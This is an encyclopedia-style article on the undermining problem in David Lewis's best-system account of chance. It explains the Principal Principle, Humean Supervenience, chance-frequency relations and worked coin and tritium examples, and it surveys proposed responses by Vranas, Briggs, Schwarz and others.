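# Undermining in Lewis's best-system account of chance

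## What are chance, credence and the best-system account?

Undermining is a problem in the philosophy of probability for the best-system account of chance, a theory the American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) worked on from about 1975 until the mid-1990s. On this account, the chances in a world depend on everything that happens there, including what has yet to happen. So today's chances can allow a future that would have made those chances different. Lewis also held that a reasonable person's beliefs should follow the chances, and he noticed that the two ideas together lead to a contradiction. Philosophers have argued ever since about which idea has to change, and by how much.

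### Credence and chance

A chance, in this sense, is the objective probability of a single event, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion. For example, an atom of tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen, has a 50% chance of decaying within the next 12.26 years, a 75% chance of decaying within twice that time, and about a 5.5% chance of decaying within the next year. These figures use Lewis's half-life of 12.26 years. The nuclear data evaluation by Purcell and Sheu (2015), *3H β− decay*, gives 12.32 years, but the difference does not affect the philosophical argument.

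Credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1. A chemist who knows the half-life of tritium will have a credence of 0.5 that a particular tritium atom will decay within 12.26 years. Someone who mistakes the atom for ordinary hydrogen, which is stable, may have a credence close to 0. The chance that the atom will decay in that time is 0.5, whatever either person believes.

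People also believe things on a supposition. Conditional credence measures this, and the usual definition is a quotient:

C(A given B) = C(A and B) / C(B)

Suppose a technician finds an unlabelled flask. She has a credence of 0.6 that a certain atom in it is tritium and 0.4 that it is ordinary hydrogen. Her credence that the atom is tritium and decays within 12.26 years is 0.3. Her credence that it decays in that time, given that it is tritium, is therefore 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5.

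In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), Lewis stressed that chance makes sense for one atom on one occasion, whether or not any similar atoms exist, and that chances change with time. In his example, a person enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. At the start she has, say, a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. Some bad turns lower this to 26% by 11:30, some good ones raise it to 78% by 11:45, and she arrives at 11:49. From then on, the chance that she reaches the centre by noon is 100%, because past events are no longer chancy.

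### The Principal Principle

Lewis used a short quiz to show how credence, or degree of belief, should respond to chance. Suppose you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon today. Your credence that it will land heads should then be 50%. Now suppose you also know that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but you remain sure that the chance at noon is 50%. Your certainty about the chance may be unreasonable, but as long as you have it, your credence in heads should stay at 50%. The earlier tosses are relevant to the noon toss only as evidence about its chance, and you are already sure of that chance.

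If you are unsure of the chance of an outcome, your credence in that outcome should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by your credence in each. In Lewis's example, you have a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be (0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 62%.

The rule behind these answers is what Lewis called the Principal Principle, because he thought it captured all we know about chance. In words: credence in A, given that the chance of A is x and given any admissible evidence, should be x. As a formula:

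C(A given X and E) = x

Here C is a reasonable initial credence function, the credences of a reasonable person before they have any evidence. X is the proposition that the chance of A at some time t equals x, and E is any evidence admissible at t and compatible with X. x must be a particular number. If we could replace it with the phrase "the chance of A, whatever it is", the principle would require people to match their credences to chances they don't know, which is absurd.

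The principle applies only if your evidence is admissible, meaning that it bears on an outcome only by way of the outcome's chance. The coin's record is admissible before noon, but news from the future is not. If a thoroughly reliable time traveller tells you that your tritium atom decays next spring, you should still think that its present chance of decaying in the next 12.26 years is 50%. Yet your credence that it decays in that time should now be close to 1. The principle does not apply here because you know something about how the chance process turns out.

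Lewis did not define admissibility. He pointed out that the principle would never apply if no evidence were admissible, and would contradict itself if all evidence were, because one could then take A itself as the evidence, and credence in A given A is 1, whatever the chance. He described two broad kinds of information that he took to be admissible. One is history up to the time in question (as a rule, since a past with time travellers in it would cause trouble). The other is information about how chances depend on history, such as the fact that any tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying in a year. Information about later chances is often inadmissible. For example, someone who learns at 11:00 that the person in the labyrinth will have only a 26% chance at 11:30 learns that her first half hour will go badly.

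This second kind of information matters for everything that follows. Let H be the complete history of the world so far. Let T be the world's chance theory, the proposition that states all its probabilistic laws and so settles how chances depend on history. In 1980 Lewis counted both as admissible. H and T together entail what the present chance of A is, so once they are given there is no need to state that chance separately, and the principle becomes

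C(A given H and T) = P(A)

where P is the present chance function. In other words, a reasonable person who knew all of history so far and all the probabilistic laws, and nothing more, would have credences that match the chances exactly. Lewis drew some consequences from this version alone. Chances must obey the mathematical laws of probability, for instance, because reasonable credences do.

### Humean Supervenience

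The Principal Principle leaves open what chance is. On one view, chance is a propensity, a basic physical quantity like mass or charge. Lewis wanted an account that required fewer basic quantities.

Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* (1986), described the world as "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". The mosaic consists of points of space and time, the distances between them, and the qualities found at each point, such as the strength of a field. It covers the future as well as the past. It contains nothing modal, so it includes no facts about what must happen, what could have happened or what was likely to happen. Humean Supervenience is the thesis that the mosaic fixes everything else, so that no two worlds with the same mosaic differ in their laws, causes or chances. Lewis named it after David Hume, who denied that there are necessary connections between events.

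Lewis did not think that the thesis holds in every possible world, since some worlds might contain extra ingredients. He said that he would give it up for our own world if physics taught him that it was false. He meant to defend it against purely philosophical arguments, which required finding a place in the mosaic for one apparently modal thing after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *David Lewis* lists laws, chances, causation, dispositions and even colours among the things he tried to place.

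Chance is harder to treat this way than most things. The mosaic contains the moment at which each tritium atom decays, if it ever does, but no 50% chance of decay. Schwarz (2014) observes in *Best System Approaches to Chance* that an event's having a certain chance seems to entail neither that it happens nor that it doesn't.

The most direct way to get chances out of a mosaic is simple frequentism, on which the chance of an outcome equals its frequency in all of history. If 517 of the 1,000 coin tosses that ever take place land heads, the chance of heads is 0.517. This view is perfectly Humean and easy to calculate with, but it has some silly results. Schwarz notes that if radium atoms have a 50% chance of decaying within 1,600 years, then on this view exactly half of them must do so, which would let us infer from the half-life that the number of radium atoms in the history of the universe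 is even.

### From laws to chances

The best-system account is similar to simple frequentism but more careful. It starts as a theory of laws without probability, based on ideas from John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey.

On the best-system account, the laws of nature are the regularities that follow from the best of all the true deductive systems. A deductive system is a set of sentences that includes whatever follows logically from its axioms. A system is simpler if it has fewer and shorter axioms, and stronger if it contains more information about the world. These two virtues conflict. A list of every particle's position at every moment would be very strong but far too long to be simple, while a system containing only truths of logic would be very simple but contain no information about the world. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity and strength.

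The account must restrict the language in which systems are stated, because otherwise any theory could be made simple. For example, we could reduce a theory with 147 unrelated axioms to "everything is F" by introducing a predicate F that applies to a thing just in case those axioms are true in its world. Lewis prevented this by requiring that the basic vocabulary of every system stand for fundamental properties, such as mass and charge. Some of his successors have dropped the requirement, since it is hard to see how anyone could check which properties are fundamental.

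Suppose that some tritium atoms decay early and others late, with no earlier difference between them that could account for it. A system that listed every decay time would be far too long, but one that left them out would miss a pattern: about half the atoms decay within 12.26 years, half of the remainder in the next 12.26, and so on. One short probabilistic law captures this pattern, so Lewis made room for chance by allowing systems to contain probabilities.

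This account is not circular, because the probabilities in each system start out as mere numbers, so one can judge the systems without already knowing the chances. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, describes each system as containing an uninterpreted function that assigns numbers to propositions at times. Whatever a system includes about actual events must still be true, and it may not predict the outcome of any process that it also treats as chancy. To simplicity and strength Lewis added a third virtue, fit, which he measured by the probability that the system gives to the actual course of history. The best system is the one with the best balance of all three virtues, and the chances are the numbers its function assigns.

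Schwarz illustrates fit with a tiny world whose whole history is ten events with outcomes 0111000011. A system that gives 1 and 0 equal probability each time has a fit of (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. A system that gives 1 a probability of 9/10 has a much lower fit of (9/10)^5 × (1/10)^5, or about 0.000006. A third system accounts for the runs in the sequence by giving 1 a probability of 2/3 straight after another 1, and 1/3 otherwise. Its fit is about 0.002, twice that of the first system, but its rule is more complicated, and the better fit hardly justifies the added complexity for only ten events.

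Nobody has a formula for balancing simplicity, strength and fit. Fit can't distinguish between decent systems when time is continuous, because an ordinary decay law gives probability zero to an atom's decaying at any exact instant, and so every decent system gives the actual history probability zero. Adam Elga proposed in 2004 to compare systems instead by the probabilities they give to a well-chosen set of truths about history. What counts as simple may also depend partly on us, but Lewis hoped that one system would come out far ahead by any sensible standard. These questions matter little for the problem of undermining, which depends only on the central idea that the whole mosaic, future included, determines the chances.

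### How chances relate to frequencies

In simple cases the best-system account agrees with simple frequentism because of how fit is calculated. Suppose history contains n coin tosses, all alike in every respect that a simple system could mention, and k of them land heads. A system that gives heads the same probability h on every toss, independently of the others, has a fit of h^k × (1 − h)^(n − k). This quantity is largest when h equals k/n, the frequency of heads. The more tosses there are, the more steeply fit falls on either side of k/n.

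Simplicity can still make the chance differ from the frequency. With 517 heads in 1,000 tosses, setting h to 0.517 gives a fit only about 1.8 times as high as setting it to 1/2. That is a small gain for a less simple number, so the best system may well round to 1/2. With 517,000 heads in a million tosses, the frequency is the same, but the more exact value improves fit by a factor of about 10^251, so the best system would not round. If the million tosses had produced 500,123 heads, rounding to 1/2 would again barely reduce fit.

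The two accounts differ most clearly over rare kinds of things. Suppose that only three atoms of some isotope ever form. Under simple frequentism, the chance that such an atom decays within a given period must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, since no other frequencies are possible with three atoms. The best system does not need a separate law for this isotope. It may contain a general law that relates the half-life of any nucleus to its make-up, and the countless decays of common isotopes are enough to justify including that law. The law would give the rare isotope an ordinary half-life even if all three atoms happened to last much longer, because the chance depends on the mosaic as a whole and the isotope's own record has almost no influence on it.

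One can also reason in the other direction, from chances to frequencies. If each of n independent tosses has a chance h of landing heads, the chance of getting exactly k heads is

P(k heads in n tosses) = [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × h^k × (1 − h)^(n − k)

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This is the binomial formula. The part in square brackets is the number of different sequences that contain k heads, and the rest is the chance of each such sequence.

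A very small world makes a handy example. Its whole history is four coin tosses, two of which land heads, and simple frequentism gives its chances. The chance of heads is then 1/2 on each toss. If the tosses are also independent, the formula gives these chances, as they stand before the first toss:

| Heads in four tosses | Number of sequences | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 4/16 |
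| 2 | 6 | 6/16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4/16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 |

The frequency tends to be closer to the chance in longer sequences. A fair coin has about a 25% chance of landing heads in 45% to 55% of 10 tosses, compared with about 73% for 100 tosses and 99.9% for 1,000. But unless h is 0 or 1, every sequence has some chance of occurring. For a fair coin, even 1,000 heads in a row has a chance of (1/2)^1000. In 1980 Lewis used this fact to argue against identifying chance with frequency. There is always some chance that the two will differ, which would be impossible if they were the same thing.

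### What the account is an account of

Lewis insisted that the best-system account is about what makes the chances what they are. It is easy to mistake for advice on how to estimate chances, because statisticians also weigh simplicity against fit when they choose between models. As Schwarz draws the contrast, scientists judge theories by a limited set of observations and hope to predict the rest, whereas the best-system account judges them by the total history of the world, observed and unobserved, which nobody will ever have as data.

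People have to estimate chances from samples, and for that they need the Principal Principle. Suppose you think it equally likely that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 and that it is 0.8, and you then see 8 heads in 10 tosses. By the binomial formula, the chance of that result is about 4.4% on the first hypothesis and about 30% on the second. By the Principal Principle, your credence in the result, given each hypothesis, should equal its chance on that hypothesis. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, then gives you a credence of about 87% that the chance is 0.8. Even if you reason perfectly, you could still be wrong because the ten tosses were a fluke. On the best-system account, you would be wrong about the pattern in the rest of the mosaic.

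For years, Lewis believed that the account could not work. Around 1975 he had hoped for what he later called a "package deal", in which the mosaic would fix laws and chances together. By 1980 he had given up on it, because any pattern in the mosaic that determined the chances would itself have had some chance of not occurring. In 1986 he set out the plan, including fit, and explained why he thought it would fail. In the introduction to the same volume, he called chance the "one big bad bug" in his programme. This mattered to him because his accounts of laws and causation depend on the chances, so if chances did not supervene on the mosaic, neither would laws or causation. He changed his mind again in 1994, writing in *Humean Supervenience debugged* that he could "say at last how to beat the bug". Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, argues that Lewis misdiagnosed the problem of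 undermining and that the bug is still there.

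## Why is it a problem if a chance theory allows for data that would overturn it?

Any probabilistic theory allows for misleading data, and sufficiently misleading data would persuade a sensible person that the theory is false. This possibility is routine in statistics and does no harm, although it looks at first like the undermining problem in Lewis's account.

### Misleading evidence in ordinary statistics

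Suppose a factory makes two kinds of trick coin, one with a 0.3 chance of landing heads and the other with a 0.7 chance. You take a coin from a bin that holds equal numbers of each, so your credence that you have a 0.3 coin is 1/2. You toss it ten times and get seven heads. By the binomial formula, the chance of that result is about 0.9% for a 0.3 coin and about 26.7% for a 0.7 coin. Bayes' theorem then lowers your credence that you have a 0.3 coin from 50% to about 3.3%:

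(0.5 × 0.009) / (0.5 × 0.009 + 0.5 × 0.267) ≈ 0.033

Now suppose that it was a 0.3 coin after all. You reasoned well and ended up nearly sure of something false, which is unlucky but involves no contradiction. Before the first toss, you could even have worked out how much credence to give this outcome. Your credence that the coin was a 0.3 coin and would land heads seven times should have been 0.5 × 0.009, or about 0.45%. And if you had known for certain that the bias was 0.3, you could have seen the seven heads and gone on believing it.

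There is also a limit to how often a true hypothesis suffers this kind of bad luck. For any set of data, take the probability that a false rival gives to the data and divide it by the probability that the true hypothesis gives to them. The result is the likelihood ratio against the truth. For seven heads it is about 30. A true hypothesis yields a ratio of k or more against itself with a probability of at most 1/k, whatever number k may be. To see why, average the ratio over all possible data, weighting each case by its true probability:

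average ratio = Σ P_true(data) × [P_rival(data) / P_true(data)] = Σ P_rival(data) ≤ 1

The true probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of the rival's probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. If ratios of k or more had a total probability above 1/k, they alone would push the average above 1.

In the coin example, a 0.3 coin produces a ratio of about 30 or more only if it lands heads at least seven times in ten. The chance of that is about 1.1%, below the bound of about 3.4%. Ville's inequality is a stronger result. Even if you keep tossing and check the ratio after every toss, the probability that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k. So if you start with equal credence in the two hypotheses, the chance that your credence in the true one ever falls to 1% is at most 1 in 99.

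Evidence need not lead to the truth in the long run. Pruss (2012) points out that a series of experiments may grow less informative so quickly that credence in a true hypothesis never approaches 1. But if you assign the right probabilities to the results under each hypothesis, it cannot be certain that your credence in the true one will sink towards 0.

All this works because the coin's bias depends on how the coin is weighted and thrown. The tosses are evidence of the bias but do not constitute it. That evidence can be misleading, so a coin with a bias of 0.3 can still produce a record of seven heads.

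### When the outcomes make the chances

If your ten tosses are the only coin tosses that ever take place, and simple frequentism is true, then seven heads make the chance of heads 0.7, rather than merely being evidence for it. The theory that the chance is 0.3 still gives seven heads a probability of 0.9%, by the same formula as before. Yet it is impossible for the chance to be 0.3 and seven of the ten tosses to land heads, a combination to which an ordinary statistician would give a credence of 0.45%.

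People who agree that chances and frequencies go together may mean different things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* explains, they may mean only that frequencies are good evidence for chances, which nearly everyone accepts, or they may mean that the values of the chances depend on the frequencies, which is a claim about what chances are.

On Lewis's account, the outcomes of chance processes help determine the chances, along with simplicity and the rest of the mosaic. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, takes from Michael Thau the consequence that someone who knew how every chance process in the universe turned out would be in a position to know the chances with certainty. If chances are propensities, even this person could be wrong, because the whole history of the universe might have been a fluke. A Humean can accept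 that even a very large sample may mislead, but not that the complete record could.

The best-system account lets chance and frequency differ more than simple frequentism does, but only up to a limit. Bhogal and Hicks, in *What Chance Doesn’t Know*, imagine a world with exactly ten million coin tosses and little else. If about half of them land heads in no obvious order, the best system will probably include a law that coins have a 50% chance of landing heads. If they all land heads, that law would fit the tosses very badly, and "coins always land heads" would be just as simple and much more informative. So in a world where the chance is 1/2, the coins do not all land heads. But if each toss is independent and has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, the probability of ten million heads in a row is (1/2)^10,000,000, which is tiny but greater than zero.

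Bhogal and Hicks add that the example works only if there are no similar events elsewhere. If the world also contained many dice and roulette wheels, one general law covering them and the coins might be the best overall, and the coins might keep their 50% chance despite their record.

### Undermining futures

Lewis's example in *Humean Supervenience debugged* was tritium. There is a tiny chance today that the great majority of all tritium atoms in history have yet to form, and that every one of these will decay within a few minutes. Lewis thought that if this happened, the half-life of tritium over the whole of history would certainly be far less than 12.26 years on simple frequentism, and very likely so on the best-system account.

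The chance of such a future is easy to calculate. An atom with a half-life of 12.26 years has about a 1 in 1.9 million chance of decaying within its first five minutes. The chance that a hundred such atoms all do so is about 1 in 10^627. Each further atom makes the chance smaller, but no finite number of atoms brings it to zero.

This is an undermining future. More exactly, let H be the history of a world up to some time, and let T be its chance theory. A possible future F is undermining at that time if

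- the present chance of F is greater than zero, and
- H and F together are incompatible with T.

Briggs uses a slightly narrower definition, which requires F to be incompatible with H together with the present chance of F. The ten million heads meet both definitions. If they had occurred, the chance theory would have been different, and the chance of ten million heads would have been 1.

*Who's Afraid of Undermining?* (Vranas 2002) explains how undermining futures follow from the structure of Lewis's view. Lewis held that present chances depend on the whole of history, including the future. There must then be two possible worlds that have the same history up to now but different present chances. Since a world's whole history fixes its chances, these worlds must have different futures. Now imagine that the first world had continued as the second does. Its whole history would have matched the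 second world's, so its present chances would have too, and they would have differed from its actual ones. If the first world's actual chances give that continuation any probability, it is an undermining future.

If a large number of short-lived tritium atoms appeared a thousand years from now, today's chances would have been different all along, and today's physicists would have been wrong about the half-life. The chances would not change when the atoms appeared, so nothing here runs backwards in time. But how much the future could alter the overall record depends on the moment one considers. Early in the history of a small world, when its coin has landed only a few times, a million further heads would far outweigh the earlier results, whereas after the last toss no future can change the record.

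Lewis held that an undermining future could happen in one sense, because it has some chance of happening, but not in another, because its happening would contradict the truth about the present chances. He called this "certainly very peculiar" but did not think it refuted his view. However, other philosophers have argued that anything with a positive chance must be possible while the chances are what they are.

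### Lewis's derivation

The peculiarity becomes a contradiction once we consider credence. In 1986 Lewis described his unease about undermining as a vague worry, and added that the Principal Principle provides a way to turn it into a proper argument. Let F be an undermining future, and let E be the conjunction of H and T.

1. E entails that the present chance of F is a certain number x, and x is greater than 0, because F is an undermining future.
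2. E is admissible, so by the Principal Principle C(F given E) = x.
3. Therefore C(F given E) > 0.
4. But H and F together are incompatible with T, so F and E cannot both be true.
5. A reasonable person gives no credence to what cannot be true, so C(F and E) = 0.
6. By the definition of conditional credence, C(F given E) = C(F and E) / C(E) = 0.
7. Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other.

The Principal Principle requires someone who knows the whole past and all the probabilistic laws to give the flood of short-lived tritium a small positive credence, equal to its chance. But this person can also work out that the flood would make the laws different from what they are, and so can give it zero credence.

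Dismissing x as too small to matter would not help, because the argument works for any positive number. Vranas gives the example of a future that has a present chance of 60% but would, if it came about, make that present chance 55%. If this future came about and its chance were also 60%, it would have two different chances at the same time, which is impossible. Yet the Principal Principle would require a credence of 60% in that future, given a history and a chance theory that together exclude it.

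### The four-toss world

Undermining is easiest to study in a small example, such as the four-toss world introduced earlier. Two of the four tosses land heads, so under simple frequentism the world's chance theory, T, gives heads a chance of 1/2 on each independent toss.

T assigns a chance of 1/16 to each of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses, but T is true only in the six with exactly two heads. Before the first toss, T therefore assigns a chance of 6/16, or 0.375, to its own truth. The other ten sequences are undermining futures, with a total chance of 0.625. For example, T assigns a chance of 1/16 to four heads in a row, but if that happened, the chance of heads would have been 1.

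The other possible theories in this little world are those that go with zero, one, three or four heads:

| Heads in all of history | Chance of heads on each toss | Chance of the theory's being true, calculated from that theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 27/64, or about 0.42 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 6/16, or 0.375 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 27/64, or about 0.42 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Only the two theories that leave nothing to chance are free of undermining futures.

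Before the first toss there is no history, so E is just T. By the Principal Principle, credence in four heads, given T, should be 1/16. But four heads are incompatible with T, so that credence should be 0. If T also takes the place of A in the principle, credence in T, given T, should be 0.375, although credence in any proposition given itself is 1.

The contradiction can arise even when the undermining future is a single ordinary coin toss rather than a long run of luck, because how the toss lands helps determine what its own chance was. Suppose the first three tosses land heads, heads, tails. If T is true, the last toss must land tails, since another head would make three heads out of four. So given this history and T, credence in heads on the last toss should be 0. But T gives that toss a 1/2 chance of landing heads, so the Principal Principle requires a credence of 1/2.

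Ismael (2008), in *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug*, points out that on any Humean account of this kind, the present chances contain some information about the future, namely that no undermining future will occur. In the four-toss world, after heads, heads, tails, this information is enough to determine the result of the last toss.

The example exaggerates how common undermining is on Lewis's own account. Simple frequentism requires chance to match frequency exactly, so undermining becomes more likely as worlds get larger. With 1,000 tosses, the chance of exactly 500 heads is only about 2.5%, so the theory that the chance is 1/2 would have a 97.5% chance of being false. The best-system account allows some mismatch, because it can round the frequency to a simpler number. If 1/2 remained the best value for anything from, say, 450 to 550 heads, the theory would have about a 99.9% chance of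 being true. Undermining futures would then be rare, but the derivation requires only one.

### What the derivation assumes

The proposed repairs each target some part of the derivation, and it uses more assumptions than the seven lines suggest:

- The Principal Principle is a correct rule for reasonable credence.
- Both H and T are admissible.
- Whole futures have chances, and not just single events such as one toss or one decay.
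- Some future with a positive present chance is incompatible with H and T together.
- A reasonable person gives zero credence to any combination that reflection alone can rule out.
- E has positive credence to begin with, as otherwise the quotient would be undefined.

Lewis had committed himself to most of these well before 1994. In 1980 he held that it makes sense to speak of the chance of exactly seven heads in eleven tosses, and he assumed that if two propositions have chances, so does their conjunction. He also required a reasonable initial credence function to give some credence, perhaps infinitesimal, to every proposition true in at least one possible world. His reason was that someone who started with zero credence in a possibility and learned from experience in the standard way could never come to believe it.

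Briggs gives a further reason for thinking that whole futures have chances. Scientists often explain a pattern of outcomes by pointing out that the trials are independent, meaning that the chance of several outcomes together is the product of their separate chances. That explanation makes no sense unless the outcomes have a joint chance. The binomial formula also depends on joint chances.

Briggs takes the incompatibility of F and E to be knowable by "reflection alone", without evidence. Calling it "impossible" for both to be true would not be enough, because reasonable people can be unsure of some necessary truths, such as that water is H2O, which it took chemistry to discover. In the four-toss world, anyone who accepts simple frequentism can recognize the incompatibility just by counting heads. For real tritium, it is less clear that reflection is enough, because nobody has an exact formula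 for the best system.

According to Briggs, the argument threatens not only Lewis's account but any view on which a complete record of outcomes would settle the chances, even if the view doesn't say the same about laws and causes. Vranas denies that the argument is valid as it stands, because Lewis claimed Humean Supervenience only for worlds like ours, so F and E might both be true in a world unlike ours.

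### Changing minds and changing the facts

In Lewis's sense, a future undermines a theory if it would make the theory false, whether or not anybody notices. This differs from the everyday sense, in which evidence undermines a theory if it gives people good reason to doubt it.

*Lewis* (2014), a blog post on the 1994 paper, adopts the everyday reading, on which a probabilistic model is undermined if it gives positive probability to data that would make a rational person switch to another model. On that reading, Lewis's claim that F and E are inconsistent looks like an elementary mistake, and the post objects that a frequency can differ from the underlying probability. That objection would be correct for the seven heads from the trick coin. But Lewis was talking about the frequency over the whole of history, and on his account that frequency can't differ much from the chance in a world made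 up of enough similar tosses. Lewis anticipated this misreading and insisted in the paper that "this is not epistemology".

The two kinds of undermining can occur separately. Suppose a coin lands heads in 80 of its first 100 tosses, but almost exactly half of the million tosses in the world's history land heads. Anyone who stopped watching after the first 100 would have good reason to doubt that the chance was 1/2, and would be wrong. Now suppose the flood of short-lived tritium appears long after the last living thing has died. It would change nobody's mind, but it would make today's textbooks wrong about the half-life.

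The calculations also differ. With the trick coin, you could put the chance of seven heads on each hypothesis straight into Bayes' theorem. Schwarz, in *Undermining and confirmation*, warns that this goes wrong when a hypothesis gives positive probability to data that are incompatible with it. Credence in the data, given the hypothesis, is then zero, however high that probability is.

The four-toss world shows how large the error can be. Suppose you start with a credence of 1/5 in each of the five theories in the table, and then see four heads. If you use the chances in Bayes' theorem as usual, your credence that the chance of heads is 1 rises to about 72%. About 23% goes to the theory that it is 3/4, and about 4.5% to the theory that it is 1/2. But there are no more tosses to come, and on simple frequentism four heads out of four make the chance 1, so your credence in that theory should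 be 100%. You have left the other 28% on theories you can already rule out.

Schwarz notes that the same problem affects likelihoodism, the view that how well evidence supports a theory depends only on the probability the theory gives to that evidence. The theory that the chance of heads is 1/2 gives four heads a probability of 1/16, both in the four-toss world and in an ordinary world where the coin has thousands of tosses to come. Yet four heads refute the theory in the four-toss world and are only weak evidence against it in the ordinary one.

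## Can the contradiction be avoided by giving up one of its premises?

The Principal Principle seems so obvious that Humeans have looked hard for another premise to give up. One could say that the chances depend on the past alone, or deny that they depend on the mosaic at all. Some philosophers have instead denied that undermining futures are strictly impossible, that anyone could have the evidence the derivation uses, or that statements about chance describe facts.

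### Chances fixed by the past

If the past alone determined the present chances, two worlds with the same history so far would have the same chances now, whatever happened later. This would mean rejecting the premise that some future with a positive chance is incompatible with H and T. A Humean could accept this, since the mosaic would still fix everything.

In the simplest version, the chance of heads equals the frequency of heads so far. If the first three tosses in the four-toss world landed heads, heads, tails, the last toss would have a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Either result is compatible with that chance, so a credence of 2/3 in heads leads to no contradiction.

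Lewis nevertheless rejected the idea in 1994, for three reasons. One was that it leaves the earliest moments of a world without proper chances. There may have been chance events from the start, when there was no past to contain a pattern. Before the first toss, the frequency of heads is 0/0, which is undefined. If the first toss lands heads, the frequency so far is 1, so the second toss and every later one are certain to land heads.

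Lewis also objected that the chances would fluctuate. Each new decay would change the record and therefore the half-life, whereas physicists treat the half-life of tritium as constant. A best system for the past alone would be steadier than a simple frequency, because its chances could stay at a round number like 1/2 while the frequency in the record remained close to it. But the chance would still jump whenever another number became the better summary.

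The third objection was that the chances would drift. Outcomes would change the chances, which would affect later outcomes, and nothing would pull the chances back. Suppose a world starts with one head and one tail, so that the next toss has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. If it does, the chance rises to 2/3, and after another head it is 3/4. The chance of three heads in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what it would be for an ordinary fair coin. In general, after h heads in n tosses, the expected frequency after one more toss is

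(h/n) × (h + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − h/n) × h/(n + 1) = h/n

So if the chance has moved from 1/2 to 0.6, its expected value from then on is 0.6. In this world, every number of heads in the next eight tosses, from zero to eight, has the same chance, 1/9. A fair coin, by contrast, has a 27% chance of landing heads exactly four times in eight and a 0.4% chance of landing heads every time.

The drift slows as the record gets longer. Suppose that 50 of the first 100 tosses land heads and a million more follow. If the chance of heads stays at 1/2, the overall frequency of heads is practically certain to end up between 0.45 and 0.55. If the chance of heads on each toss equals the frequency of heads so far, there is about a 32% chance that the overall frequency ends up outside that range. A defender could reply that the half-life of a common isotope would hardly move after many billions of decays, but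 its value would still be the result of luck early in the world's history, and the half-lives of rare isotopes would go on drifting.

Vranas also mentions the possibility that an atom's present structure fixes its chance of decaying, so that neither the past record nor the future matters. This also removes undermining, but a Humean has to explain what connects the structure to the chance. If the connection is a law that depends on the whole mosaic, a strange enough future would change the law, and undermining returns. If the connection holds in every possible world, it looks like the kind of necessary connection that Humeans reject.

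### Chance as a basic quantity

One can also give up Humean Supervenience. Khawaja (2022), in *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*, lists several things that chances might then be: basic propensities, relations between universals, or parts of laws that are irreducibly random. On any of these views, a coin could land heads on all ten million tosses in history even though its chance of landing heads was 1/2 throughout. There are then no undermining futures, and misleading frequencies are no more of a problem than they are in ordinary statistics.

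For Lewis, this would have meant abandoning the project that his account of chance was supposed to complete. Briggs adds that a philosopher who accepts basic chances has little reason left to resist basic laws and dispositions.

Lewis had a further complaint that does not depend on loyalty to Hume. Suppose that each atom has, besides its mass and charge, another basic quantity whose value is 0.5 for some atoms and 0.9 for others. Why should learning that the value is 0.9 make you 90% confident that the atom will decay within a certain time? Learning its mass does not commit you to any particular credence. Calling the quantity "chance" doesn't help, because the question is whether it deserves the name. Lewis thought nobody should call a feature of the world chance before showing how knowledge of it could constrain reasonable belief. He could see, if only dimly, how knowledge of frequencies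 and symmetries might do this, but not how knowledge of what he called a "primitive whatnot" could. Khawaja tries to supply the missing justification.

### A contradiction only in worlds like ours

Vranas keeps both the Principal Principle and Humean Supervenience as Lewis stated it. He denies that the contradiction follows from them, because Lewis claimed Humean Supervenience only for worlds like ours, which are roughly those with no fundamental properties alien to our world. Vranas imagines a world with the same mosaic as ours that also contains stuff with no location, which undergoes its own kind of random decay. That world has more kinds of chance event than ours, so there is no obvious reason why its chances should be the same.

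So an undermining future F might be true together with H and T in a world of this kind. The combination is then false but possible, and a reasonable person may give it some credence.

According to Vranas, most of those who had defended the derivation in print, including Lewis, accepted this point but thought the argument was easy to fix. Lewis wrote to Vranas in 1998 that the world with the flood of short-lived tritium would be a world like ours, since quick decays require no alien properties. Vranas replied that more than one world has that flood. A description of the mosaic does not settle what else a world contains, so some of these worlds may also contain alien properties.

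One might try to repair the argument by considering only worlds like ours. H, F and T cannot all be true in a world like ours, so a reasonable person gives zero credence to their all being true in such a world. We know without any evidence that our world is like ours, so that claim gets a credence of 1. Therefore H, F and T together get zero credence.

Vranas shows that the same reasoning would let us detect any falsehood without investigating. Suppose that a coin in the next room has landed tails, but you haven't looked, and you name the actual world "Alpha", whatever it is like. The coin landed tails in Alpha, so it is impossible that Alpha is the actual world and the coin landed heads. You should therefore give that combination zero credence. But you know without looking that Alpha is the actual world, because that is how you introduced the name. So you should give zero credence to heads,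 although you have no idea how the coin landed.

Vranas suspects that the mistake lies in the rule that we should give every necessary truth a credence of 1. The rule fails for truths that we cannot discover by reflection. We may be unable to discover by reflection what is true in all worlds like ours, because that depends on which properties our world happens to contain.

The drawback of this way out is easiest to see in the four-toss world. Let U be the claim that simple frequentism holds in worlds like ours. Vranas accepts that reflection alone rules out the combination of U, T and an undermining future. T gives the undermining futures a total chance of 0.625. By the Principal Principle, that should be your credence in them, given T, and all of it must go to cases in which U is false. The Principal Principle therefore limits your credence in simple frequentism, given T, to at most 0.375.

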